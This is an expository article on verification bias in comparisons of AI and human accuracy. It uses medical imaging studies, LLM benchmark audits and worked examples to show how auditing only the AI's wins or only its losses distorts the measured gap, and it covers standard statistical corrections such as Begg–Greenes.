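# Auditing AI-human disagreements in only one direction, and the verification bias this creates

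## AI-human disagreements and how they are audited

When an AI system and a person give different answers to the same question, an audit can determine who was right. An adjudicator, which may be another person, a panel or a test, establishes the correct answer. Audits take time and money, so people rarely audit every disagreement. Often they check only the disagreements in which the human's answer was used, or only those in which the AI's was. Estimates of the AI's and the human's accuracy then depend on which cases people chose to check, an error that medical statisticians call verification bias.

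A 60-year-old woman with cardiovascular risk factors but no symptoms had a CT scan of her coronary arteries. The radiologist did not report a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, later ran a commercial AI program on the same scan, and the program marked a clot in the upper right lung. The radiologist's answer was the default verdict, the one that stands if nobody audits the case, because a patient's doctors go by the report. To audit the disputed scans, a heart and chest radiologist with 20 years' experience and a second-year resident re-read them together without knowing either answer. In this woman's case, the AI was right.

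### The table of cases

Her scan was one of 1,534. A text-reading program sorted the radiologists' reports into those that mentioned a clot and those that did not, which gives this table:

| | Report: clot | Report: no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: clot** | 10 | 17 |
| **AI: no clot** | 0 | 1,507 |

The AI and the report agreed that there was a clot in 10 cases and that there was none in 1,507. They disagreed in 17 cases, and in all 17 the AI marked a clot where the report apparently had none. The two reviewers confirmed 12 of these clots and rejected five. Two of the 12 disagreements were merely clerical, because the radiologist had written the clot down and the text-reading program had overlooked it. That makes 22 known clots, of which the radiologists had missed 10 and the AI none.

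Nobody re-examined the 1,507 scans that both the AI and the radiologist had cleared, so the study would not have found a clot that both missed. A case where the two agree and are both wrong is a shared error. Brin and colleagues caution that their design may therefore have inflated the AI's perfect record.

The same table works for any task once the default verdict is added. A disagreement counts as an AI win if the AI's answer stands and as an AI loss if the human's answer stands.

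| Kind of case | Answer that stands without an audit | What an audit can find |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The common answer | Both right, or both wrong (shared error) |
| AI win | The AI's | AI right, or AI wrong |
| AI loss | The human's | Human right, or human wrong |

When an AI and a human disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If both are wrong, they gave the same answer, so an audit of disagreements will never find the error. When a question has more than two possible answers, they can also both be wrong in different ways.

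Counting shared errors requires a source of truth that does not depend on either answer. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, residents missed 12 brain bleeds. The AI flagged six of them, and the other six were shared errors. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) followed 45,602 women in British breast screening for 39 months after a mammogram. Cancer was found in 723 of them, and in about 35% of these cases neither the first human reader nor the AI had recalled the woman. Nearly all of these cancers were found between screenings or at the next round three years later, and some may not have been visible on the first mammogram, so some of these cases may not have been errors. Neither of the two screening centres would have reviewed these cases further, because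 one sends only disagreements to arbitration and the other sends every case that at least one reader recalls.

### Reference standard, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Follow-up of this kind is a reference standard, the best available method for establishing the truth about a case. Other studies use a biopsy, a better scan or a panel of specialists. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a reader, human or AI, answers correctly by the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the reader calls negative.

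Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy can rank AI and human readers differently. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, compared radiologists with AI programs on 3,902 emergency head scans, 176 of which showed a brain bleed. The first radiologist to read each scan found 152 of the bleeds (a sensitivity of 86.4%) and cleared 3,705 of the 3,726 scans without one (a specificity of 99.4%). The best AI program found 159 bleeds (90.3%) and cleared 3,687 of the scans without one (99.0%). The AI caught more bleeds, but the radiologists gave 11 more correct answers overall, so the accuracy gap (the AI's accuracy minus the human's) is about −0.3 percentage points. Because bleeds are rare in this population, a program that never reported one would be 95.5% accurate.

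To set the reference standard in that study, specialists reviewed the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or AI program had flagged. The remaining 3,517 were counted as true negatives without further review because neither the two radiologists nor the three programs had flagged them. Agreement among five readers is stronger evidence than agreement among two, but this is the same arrangement that Brin and colleagues used.

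### Sorting by outcome and sorting by label

Disagreements can be sorted by outcome or by label, and the two are easy to confuse. Sorting by outcome separates cases where the AI's answer stands (AI wins) from cases where the human's does (AI losses). Sorting by label separates cases where the AI answered positive and the human negative from cases where the reverse happened.

When an AI and a radiologist disagree, the possible mistakes depend on which of them reported a fracture. If the AI says "fracture" and the radiologist says "no fracture", then either the AI has raised a false alarm or the radiologist has missed a fracture. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, sorts disagreements in both directions this way. Most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 cases. In 27 of them, the AI reported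 a fracture and the majority did not, and the AI was right three times. In the other 59, the majority reported a fracture and the AI did not, and the AI was right seven times.

The outcome depends on something else, namely the rule for what happens when nobody intervenes. The same pair of answers can be an AI win in one clinic and an AI loss in the next:

| Disagreement by label | Rule: the human's answer stands | Rule: any positive answer stands | Rule: the AI's "normal" stands, otherwise the human decides |
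|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive, human negative | AI loss | AI win | AI loss |
| AI negative, human positive | AI loss | AI loss | AI win |

The first rule applied to the heart scans. Warren and colleagues used the second rule for their figures before arbitration, counting a case as recalled if either reader recalled it. The label and the outcome match only under this second rule.

The first and third rules both appear in a German screening study by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software tags some mammograms as normal, and it raises an alert when it rates a mammogram as highly suspicious and the radiologist has just called it unsuspicious. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.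 When a radiologist finds something suspicious on a mammogram that the AI tagged as normal, there is no alert, but the case can go to a consensus conference, like any other suspicious case. That happened 8,032 times and yielded 20 cancers. The radiologist's reading was the default in both kinds of disagreement, so both consist of AI losses, but the checks are quite different. An alert prompts one radiologist to reconsider a reading made moments ago, while a consensus conference brings together at least three radiologists.

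Eisemann and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the AI's "normal" were final and no radiologist read those mammograms. The 8,032 cases would change from AI losses to AI wins, although their labels would stay the same, and screening would miss the 20 cancers among them. Readers therefore can't tell from a statement like "we audited the cases where the AI was positive and the human negative" whether the audit covered AI wins or losses unless they also know the rule for settling disagreements.

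### When the human's answers are the key

In much of AI evaluation, the default verdict is an answer key that people write in advance, and a grader marks the AI against it. Every disagreement therefore counts as an AI loss, and every "correct" mark is an agreement. The AI cannot win a disagreement or outscore the key, however good it is.

In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treated radiologists' reports as the correct readings of chest X-rays from a Taiwanese emergency department. The AI and the radiologists both found a fracture in 431 cases, and neither did in 18,972. Only the AI found a fracture in 1,357 cases, and only the radiologists did in 148. The study counts all 1,505 disagreements as AI errors, so the AI's published accuracy of 92.8% is its rate of agreement with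 the reports.

The team then reviewed 11 of the 1,357 cases, chosen because they were clinically interesting and had a CT scan from the same visit. The CT confirmed a fracture in seven. The team checked none of the 148. To their credit, Huang and colleagues did not change their results because of these 11 cases. They call the cases illustrative and warn that changing the reference standard after a study has ended can itself introduce bias.

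Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers test language models, have the same structure. An answer marked "correct" may be right, or it may repeat a mistake in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up parts of 15 benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one model had got "wrong". They call their count of bad questions a lower bound, because this method misses any flawed question on which all the models match the key.

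### Why people audit in one direction

The plainest reason for auditing in only one direction is to save expert time. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. On four of them, "to reduce the burden of expert review", the physicists saw only questions on which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol as wrong. Even checking all disagreements takes more expert time when an AI is one of the readers. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, Warren and colleagues found that replacing the second human reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158, and they reckoned that each arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Across five British screening services, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation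 of AI for breast cancer screening*, reported a 60% increase in arbitration readings.

Expert time is scarce, so it makes sense to use it where labels are most likely to be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical screen for suspect benchmark questions. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. Disagreement with a model is a cruder screen of the same sort. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of texts labelled by attributes of the speaker, the researchers deliberately selected many cases in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted the existing label and had people label them again. They warn of circularity, because they later evaluated the same model on the resulting dataset.

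A surprisingly low AI score also makes people doubt the answer key. Ansari and colleagues began their audit because the low scores did not match physicists' accounts of using these models in their own work. Such doubts are often justified. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so flawed labels can account for much of its measured error. In an audit of ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

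Reviewers can instead be suspicious of an AI's correct answers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review mammograms already marked up by either an AI or another radiologist. The first reader's marks stood unless the reviewer changed them. The odds that a reviewer overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This vigilance was useful, but the reviewers also rejected 13 correct AI findings. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines model solutions to science benchmark questions, looking for shortcuts behind final answers that match the key. The suspicion is sometimes misplaced, since about 3% of the sampled questions were defective, and in two cases a model's solution looked suspicious only because the model was struggling with a faulty question.

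Which disagreements are audited also depends on who complains. Students contest marks that are too low but seldom ones that are too high. Similarly, a developer whose model loses points to a faulty key has good reason to report it, but nobody has much reason to request a review of a point the model gained by mistake. The German alert builds this kind of appeal into the software, as it goes off only when a radiologist has cleared a case that the AI had rated highly suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier workflow with the same pattern, in which another radiologist reviewed mammograms that two radiologists had cleared and the AI had flagged.

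Auditors can choose cases without waiting for an appeal. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* covers the detection of brain bleeds at a British company that reads scans remotely. For the audit, 30 radiologists picked cases at random from a shared worklist, limited to clients whose records they could open. They looked at each scan before looking at the original report and the AI's output.

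## How checking one direction distorts the comparison

Auditing only the AI's wins makes it look worse than it is, and auditing only its losses makes it look better. For yes-or-no questions, the size of this error is easy to calculate if the adjudicator is always right. Real adjudicators make mistakes, which add further error.

### A constructed example

Suppose an AI and a human answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 850, and both are wrong on 30 of those. They disagree on the other 150, which the default verdict splits into 100 AI wins and 50 AI losses. That verdict is wrong for 25 of the wins, where the human was right, and 15 of the losses, where the AI was right.

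| Kind of case | Cases | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 850 | 820 | 820 |
| AI win | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| AI loss | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| All | 1,000 | 910 | 880 |

The AI's true accuracy is 91% and the human's is 88%, a gap of 3 percentage points. If every default verdict is accepted, all 850 agreements count as correct for both sides, the AI gets credit for its 100 wins, and the human gets credit for the AI's 50 losses. The AI then appears to be 95% accurate and the human 90%.

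Suppose an auditor checks only the 100 wins, finds the 25 wrong verdicts, and gives those cases to the human. Each correction moves the gap by two cases, because the AI loses a correct answer and the human gains one. The AI's lead therefore shrinks from 50 cases to zero. If the auditor checks only the 50 losses instead, 15 cases go to the AI and its lead grows from 50 cases to 80.

| Cases audited | AI's apparent accuracy | Human's apparent accuracy | Apparent gap (points) |
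|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | +5 |
| Wins only | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Losses only | 96.5% | 88.5% | +8 |
| Wins and losses | 94% | 91% | +3 |
| *True values* | *91%* | *88%* | *+3* |

An auditor who makes no mistakes can therefore report either a tie or an 8-point lead for the same AI, depending only on which disagreements they check.

### The size of the error

Let w be the number of wins and l the number of losses, and let e_w and e_l be the shares of them in which the default verdict is wrong. Agreements don't affect the gap, because the AI and the human are right or wrong together. Among the wins, the AI is right in w(1 − e_w) cases and the human in w·e_w, so the AI leads by w(1 − 2e_w). Among the losses, the human leads by l(1 − 2e_l) for the same reason. The true gap, counted in cases, is the difference:

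true gap = w(1 − 2e_w) − l(1 − 2e_l)

In the example this is 100 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.4 = 30 cases. Dividing by the total number of cases gives the difference in accuracy.

Someone who audits only the wins learns e_w but treats every loss as correctly decided, which sets e_l to zero. This can only understate the AI's standing, by 2·l·e_l, or 30 cases in the example. Someone who audits only the losses sets e_w to zero, which can only overstate the AI's standing, by 2·w·e_w, or 50 cases.

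Collecting more cases does not reduce the bias. If every count in the example doubles, the error doubles as a number of cases but stays the same in percentage points. The confidence interval gets narrower, so the wrong figure looks more certain.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found this pattern when a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not remote. The usual check, reading a sample of the postings flagged as remote, would have found few errors, because the model rarely flagged a job that was not remote. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid better than the ones it caught. As a result, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs, when the corrected figure was about 15%. Correcting the misses eliminated this error, but correcting the false alarms did not reduce it. Farahat also drew 200 new samples of the same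 size from the data, and none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

### When a partial audit is worse than none

In the constructed example, the unaudited gap is off by 2 points. Auditing only the wins increases the error to 3 points, and auditing only the losses increases it to 5, even though each audit corrects only real mistakes. Wrong wins make the AI look better and wrong losses make the human look better, so they mostly cancel out in the unaudited gap. Correcting only one set leaves the errors in the other with nothing to offset them.

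The condition for this follows from the formulas. Without an audit, the error is twice the difference between the number of wrong wins (w·e_w) and the number of wrong losses (l·e_l). After a win-only audit, it is twice the number of wrong losses. Auditing the wins therefore reduces the error only if

w·e_w > 2·l·e_l

Auditing the wins helps only if there are more than twice as many wrong wins as wrong losses, and auditing the losses helps only if there are more than twice as many wrong losses as wrong wins. If the two numbers are within a factor of two of each other, as the 25 wrong wins and 15 wrong losses are, auditing only the wins or only the losses is worse than auditing neither. These conditions depend on the number of wrong verdicts, not the rate. In the example, a loss is more likely than a win to be wrongly decided (30% against 25%), but there are still more wrong wins because there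 are twice as many wins.

Errors cancel like this in other comparisons too. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) constructs a case in which a treatment has no effect and two background factors influence who receives it. The raw comparison correctly shows no effect because the two distortions offset each other, but adjusting for just one factor makes the treatment appear beneficial. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule that the error in a comparison is the error on one side minus the error on the other. Crayton studied an automatic scorer that counts unsupported claims in language models' answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Measured against another model's labels, the scorer overcounted by 14.6 percentage points under one prompt and by 10.4 under another. Comparing the two prompts' uncorrected scores would give an error of about 4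 points, while correcting only one side would give an error of 10 or 15 points. These figures are rough because there were only 48 answers per prompt.

Medical studies that establish the truth about every case let us test the condition on real disagreements. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026), a specialist determined the correct diagnosis for 1,174 possible fractures that radiologists had assessed without AI. The radiologists were right in 1,085 cases and the AI in 1,065, and they disagreed in 182. The AI alone found 63 fractures and the radiologists alone found 71. The other 48 disagreements were false alarms, 30 by the AI and 18 by the radiologists.

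If the hospital had let any positive answer stand, the AI would have had 93 wins, 30 of them wrong, and 89 losses, 18 of them wrong. We can apply the same rule to *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore in which consultant radiologists and an AI disagreed on 319 readings. Only the AI flagged a cancer in 236 of them, and it was wrong in 79. Only the consultant flagged one in the other 83, and the consultant was wrong in 17. The table gives the AI's lead, in number of cases, under each kind of audit.

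| AI's lead, in cases | No audit | Wins only | Losses only | Both (true lead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | +50 | 0 | +80 | +30 |
| Gurabi and colleagues | +4 | −56 | +40 | −20 |
| *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* | +153 | −5 | +187 | +29 |

The fracture data has 30 wrong wins and 18 wrong losses. These counts are within a factor of two of each other, so auditing only the wins or only the losses increases the error. Auditing only the losses makes the AI look 40 cases ahead when it is 20 behind. In the mammography data, wrong wins outnumber wrong losses by more than four to one, so auditing only the wins cuts the error from 124 cases to 34, but it still makes the AI look slightly behind the consultants when it is ahead.

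An auditor who has checked only one direction can't tell whether the condition holds, because that depends on how many verdicts are wrong in the unchecked cases.

### The range of possible gaps

A one-directional audit still narrows the range of possible gaps. In the constructed example, the true gap could lie anywhere between −15 and +15 points without any audit. After the win-only audit, the apparent gap is 0, which is the true gap only if all 50 unaudited losses were decided correctly. If all 50 were wrong, the AI would gain 100 cases and lead by 10 points. The true gap therefore lies between 0 and +10 points, and the reported gap is the lowest possible value. After the loss-only audit, the true gap lies between −12 and +8 points, and the reported gap is the highest possible value.

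A partial audit can therefore show whether the AI or the human is better if its result goes against the audit's bias. If the AI is still ahead after an audit of only its wins, it is ahead, because auditing its losses could only increase its lead. Likewise, the AI is behind if it still trails after an audit of only its losses. But a loss-only audit that puts the AI ahead doesn't show which is better, as the fracture data illustrate.

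These ranges are not confidence intervals, so more data of the same kind would not narrow them. Only checking the missing cases, or making a justified assumption about them, can narrow the ranges. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives similar limits for a model's accuracy when people have checked only some of its answers. The calculation multiplies the share of unchecked answers by their unknown accuracy, which could be anything from 0 to 100%.

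Checking a few cases reduces the uncertainty very little. With no audit of the 1,505 AI losses in the rib fracture study by Huang and colleagues, the true gap could have been anywhere from −7.2 to +7.2 points. The team's 11 CT checks narrow this range only to between −7.13 and +7.16, and because those cases were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate the rest.

Assuming that the unchecked verdicts are wrong about as often as the checked ones works quite well in the constructed example. If 25% of the losses were wrong, like the wins, the gap would be 2.5 points, close to the true 3. The Singapore data suggest that this assumption is not reliable in general. The table applies the same rule, under which any positive answer stands, to readers with different levels of experience.

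| Reader | AI wins wrongly decided | AI losses wrongly decided |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 79 of 236 (33%) | 17 of 83 (20%) |
| Senior residents | 82 of 297 (28%) | 23 of 83 (28%) |
| Junior residents | 181 of 683 (27%) | 58 of 155 (37%) |

The guess would be nearly perfect for the senior residents, too high for the consultants and too low for the junior residents. One plausible reason is that less experienced readers raise more false alarms, which this rule wrongly counts as losses.

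Borrowing an error rate from another study is no safer. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a chest radiologist reviewed 546 examinations in which the AI's output differed from the original report, and sided with the report in all but two. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 31 sentences on which GPT-4o disagreed with human annotators, and found that the annotators were wrong about 14. Both studies reviewed disagreements that had been counted as AI errors, but the share counted wrongly was 0.4% in the first and 45% in the second.

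### Why the accuracy levels remain unknown

Auditing both wins and losses gives the right accuracy gap between the AI and the human, but not the right accuracy for either. In the constructed example, the AI appears to be 94% accurate and the human 91%. Both figures are 3 points too high because the 30 errors shared by the AI and the human still count as correct answers.

If nothing is known about the 850 agreements, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere between 9% and 94%, and the human's between 6% and 91%. The AI's lead is still exactly 3 points, because each shared error lowers both accuracies equally. Subtracting one range from the other ignores this and gives a gap of anywhere from −82 to +88 points. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, makes the same point about comparing models. An unread label has a single value, so it is wrong to assume one value for the first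 model and a different value for the second. In all 108 comparisons, on nine datasets, labelling the disagreements was enough to determine the more accurate model.

Relative comparisons are less robust than the gap between the two error counts. After an audit of every disagreement in the example, the AI seems to have made 60 errors and the human 90, so a report could claim that the AI makes a third fewer errors. The true counts are 90 and 120, which is the same gap but only a quarter fewer errors.

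In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, takes the stricter view that resolving disagreements with a reference standard can show which test is right more often, but not "how much more". This is too strict for overall accuracy, because the total number of cases is known and the gap can be calculated exactly. The warning does apply to sensitivity and specificity. Auditing disagreements shows how many more positive cases one reader found than the other, but calculating the difference in sensitivity also requires the total number of positive cases, including those both readers missed.

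How much this matters depends on the number of shared errors, which were rare in the fracture data. The AI and the radiologists gave 2,150 correct answers in total. The 182 disagreements account for one each, which leaves 1,968, or two for each of 984 correct agreements. The other eight of the 992 agreements were shared errors, and ignoring them would raise both accuracies by only 0.7 points. By contrast, leaving out the 35% of cancers that neither reader recalled in the British breast screening data of Warren and colleagues would inflate any difference in sensitivity by about half.

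Auditors can get around the problem by taking one side's accuracy from an earlier study and adding the gap to it. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) did this in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* for two versions of a program that detects an irregular heartbeat. The versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts judged only those. The team assumed that the old version still had its earlier specificity of 72.7%, and assumed a value for the share of recordings with the condition. This gave the new version an estimated specificity of 87.5%, close to the 88.9% it achieved on a separate set in which experts had judged every recording.

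That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the old version's specificity on the separate set was 81.4%, almost 9 points above the assumed value. If it had also been 81.4% on the original recordings, the same calculation would have given the new version a specificity of about 96%. The two sets came from different patients, so the old version may have performed worse on the original recordings. But any error in the assumed value also makes the new version's estimate wrong.

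Some performance measures can even change the winner when only the agreements change. One is F1, a common score that combines the share of true positives a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten cases, four of them truly positive. Classifiers A and B disagree on three cases. A calls all three positive, B calls all three negative, and only one is positive, so B is ahead by one case on accuracy. They also agree on three positive answers and four negative ones. The other three true positives must be somewhere among these seven agreements:

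| Where the other three true positives are | A's F1 | B's F1 | B's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the cases both call positive | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1 case |
| Among the cases both call negative | 0.20 | 0 | 1 case |

B has the higher F1 in the first situation and A in the second, although the disagreements are identical. In the main part of their evaluation, which used real predictions, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that in about a fifth of model pairs, either model could still have the higher F1 by at least 0.01 after every disagreement had a correct label.

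Measures that take confidence into account have the same problem. Kuboyama studied systems that answer their most confident cases first, using a score that penalises earlier errors more heavily. When two models give the same wrong answer, the one that was more confident in it scores worse. In the same 108 comparisons, the disagreements were always enough to compare the models on accuracy but never enough to compare them on this score.

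### More than two possible answers

With three or more possible answers, let b_w and b_l be the shares of wins and losses in which neither side is right. These cases are part of the wrongly decided shares e_w and e_l, because the default verdict is wrong in them too. Among the wins, the human is now right in only w(e_w − b_w) cases. The true gap becomes:

true gap = w(1 − 2e_w + b_w) − l(1 − 2e_l + b_l)

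A wrong verdict shifts the gap between the AI and human scores by two cases if the other side was right, and by one if neither was. Auditing only the AI's wins therefore understates its score relative to the human score by l(2e_l − b_l) cases, and auditing only its losses overstates it by w(2e_w − b_w). Here w and l are the numbers of AI wins and losses, e is the share of those verdicts that are wrong, and b is the share where neither side was right.

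Suppose that in the constructed example neither side was right in 10 of the 25 wrong wins and 6 of the 15 wrong losses. The AI's true lead is then 3.4 points instead of 3. Auditing only the wins gives a lead of 1 point, and auditing only the losses gives 7.4. Auditing both gives the correct 3.4, but only if the auditor records which side, if either, was right. An auditor who credits the other side whenever a verdict is wrong will still get 3.

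An audit can reverse a result if it wrongly counts every rejected human rating as a success for the model. Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, had GPT-5-mini rate how likely 128 published studies were to be biased, on a scale from "low" to "high". In 85 ratings, the model and the human reviewers were on opposite sides of the scale. An expert sided with the humans in 40 of these, sided with the model in 26, and chose a rating in between in 19. The humans were therefore ahead by 40 to 26. Counting the 19 in-between cases as successes for the model would have put it ahead by 45 to 40.

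*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* reviewed GPT-4o's disagreements with human annotators and counted separately the cases each side got right. The task was to decide whether a sentence about the minimum wage argued for it, against it or neither. GPT-4o was right in 13 of the 31 disagreements, the annotators in 17 and neither in one. Crediting GPT-4o with the 13 would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to 91%, but the researchers call that conclusion premature because they had not checked the sentences on which the model and the annotators agreed. The gap between GPT-4o and the annotators is more reliable. The annotators' labels served as the answer key, so every disagreement counted as a GPT-4o error, and reviewing those errors covered all the disagreements. If the reviewers judged correctly, GPT-4o got 4 fewer sentences right than the annotators out of about 200, a gap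 of 2 percentage points. Any errors they shared would lower both scores equally and leave the gap unchanged.

### What each audit pattern establishes

The table assumes yes-or-no questions, a perfect adjudicator and an audit of every case in the named categories. Its figures are for the constructed example, in which true accuracy is 91% for the AI and 88% for the human, a gap of +3 points.

| Cases audited | What is known about the accuracy gap | Possible gap (points) | What is known about accuracy (AI, human) |
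|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only that it cannot exceed the share of disagreements | −15 to +15 | Nothing beyond what the agreements allow |
| AI wins | Its lowest possible value | 0 to +10 | At most 97.5%, 92.5% |
| AI losses | Its highest possible value | −12 to +8 | At most 96.5%, 98.5% |
| AI wins and losses | Its exact value | +3 | At most 94%, 91% |
| AI wins and losses, plus a random sample of agreements | Its exact value | +3 | Estimates with a margin of error |

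## Verification bias in medical testing and its statistical correction

Medical researchers encountered one-directional checking decades before AI auditing began. The tests that settle a diagnosis are often painful, risky or expensive, so doctors order them mainly for patients whose first test was abnormal. They recommend a prostate biopsy to men with a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in their blood, but not to men with a low level. Patients with an abnormal exercise stress test usually go on to coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, while most patients with a normal result do not. Researchers who later study the accuracy of either test therefore know the true diagnosis mainly for patients who tested positive.

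David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described verification bias in 1978, calling it work-up bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a statistical correction in 1983 that researchers still use. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* lists several early surveys of how common the bias was. In one, by Greenes and Begg, 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had verification bias that the investigators had not recognised. Another survey found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. The share of studies that dealt with the bias rose slowly, from 29% in 1978–1981 to 62% in 1990–1993, according to a review cited in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008).

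### How selective biopsies distort accuracy

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80 of the ill patients and clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones. All 170 patients who test positive have a biopsy, which is always right, but only a tenth of the 830 who test negative have one. If doctors pick that tenth at random, it will include on average two of the 20 ill patients the test missed.

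| Test result | All patients: ill | All patients: healthy | With biopsy: ill | With biopsy: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 82 | 171 |

A researcher who uses only the patients who had a biopsy gets a sensitivity of 80/82, or 97.6%, and a specificity of 81/171, or 47.4%. Leaving out nine tenths of the patients who tested negative removes 18 of the test's 20 misses, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. It also removes 729 correct negatives but none of the 90 false alarms, so the test looks much less specific than it is. Overall accuracy appears to be 64% when it is 89%.

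### Partial and differential verification

In this example, some patients never have the definitive test, and the analysis leaves them out. Statisticians call this partial verification. In differential verification, those patients get a less reliable check instead, usually follow-up to see whether the disease appears, and the analysis includes everyone. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2014) explain in *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* that differential verification causes bias when the result of the test under evaluation influences which check a patient gets.

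Suppose doctors follow up the 747 patients who had no biopsy, and none of the 18 who are ill develops symptoms in time. All 747 then count as healthy, so the specificity is almost right, at 828/918 or 90.2%, but the sensitivity is still 97.6%. If follow-up revealed nine of the 18, the sensitivity would be 80/91, or 88%. Follow-up is therefore much better than nothing, but it makes a test look better than it is whenever it misses patients the test also missed.

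Differential verification can even make the worse of two tests look better. Ringham and colleagues simulated cancer screening trials in which 50,000 people took both tests. They measured each test by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random ill person a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. The better test had a true AUC of 0.78 and the worse test 0.74. The researchers set the thresholds so that the worse test accounted for nearly all the referrals of ill people to the definitive test. The known cases were then mostly people to whom the worse test had given high scores, and on average its measured AUC was higher than the better test's.

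### The Begg–Greenes correction

Selective biopsies distort a test's sensitivity because they leave out so many ill patients who tested negative. They do not distort the share of patients with a given test result who are ill, provided that doctors choose fairly among the patients with that result. Begg and Greenes therefore estimate this share separately for positive and negative results, and then apply it to everyone:

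1. Of the 170 positive patients with a biopsy, 80 were ill. Every positive patient had a biopsy, so the estimate for this group stays at 80 ill and 90 healthy.
2. Of the 83 negative patients with a biopsy, two were ill, or 2.4%. Applying this share to all 830 negative patients gives 20 ill and 810 healthy.
3. The corrected sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20), or 80%, and the corrected specificity is 810/(810 + 90), or 90%. These are the true values.

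In general, let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of patients with positive and negative results, and let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of ill patients among those with a biopsy in each group. Then:

corrected sensitivity = n₊p₊ / (n₊p₊ + n₋p₋)

corrected specificity = n₋(1 − p₋) / (n₋(1 − p₋) + n₊(1 − p₊))

Inverse-probability weighting also corrects for verification bias. It counts each patient who had a biopsy as one divided by their chance of having had it. Patients who tested positive were certain to have a biopsy, so each counts once. Patients who tested negative had a one-in-ten chance, so each one who had a biopsy counts ten times, and the two who were ill represent 20 ill patients. If only the test result affects the chance of a biopsy, and the researcher takes that chance from the observed biopsy rates, this is the same calculation as the Begg–Greenes correction. Weighting is easier to use when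 the chance depends on several things, or when auditors have fixed an audit probability for each kind of case in advance.

Multiple imputation fills in the missing diagnoses. The researcher fits a statistical model to the patients who had a biopsy and uses it to estimate every other patient's probability of being ill. A computer then randomly assigns each of those other patients a diagnosis based on these probabilities and calculates sensitivity and specificity from the completed table. It repeats this many times and averages the results to get the final estimates. The margin of error accounts for the variation between rounds.

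Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compared these methods on simulated data in which 80% of patients who tested positive and 40% of those who tested negative had the definitive test. In one setting, with 1,000 patients of whom 40% were ill, the true sensitivity was 60% and the true specificity was 90%. The uncorrected estimates averaged 75.2% and 81.8%, while all three corrections came within 0.2 percentage points of the true values.

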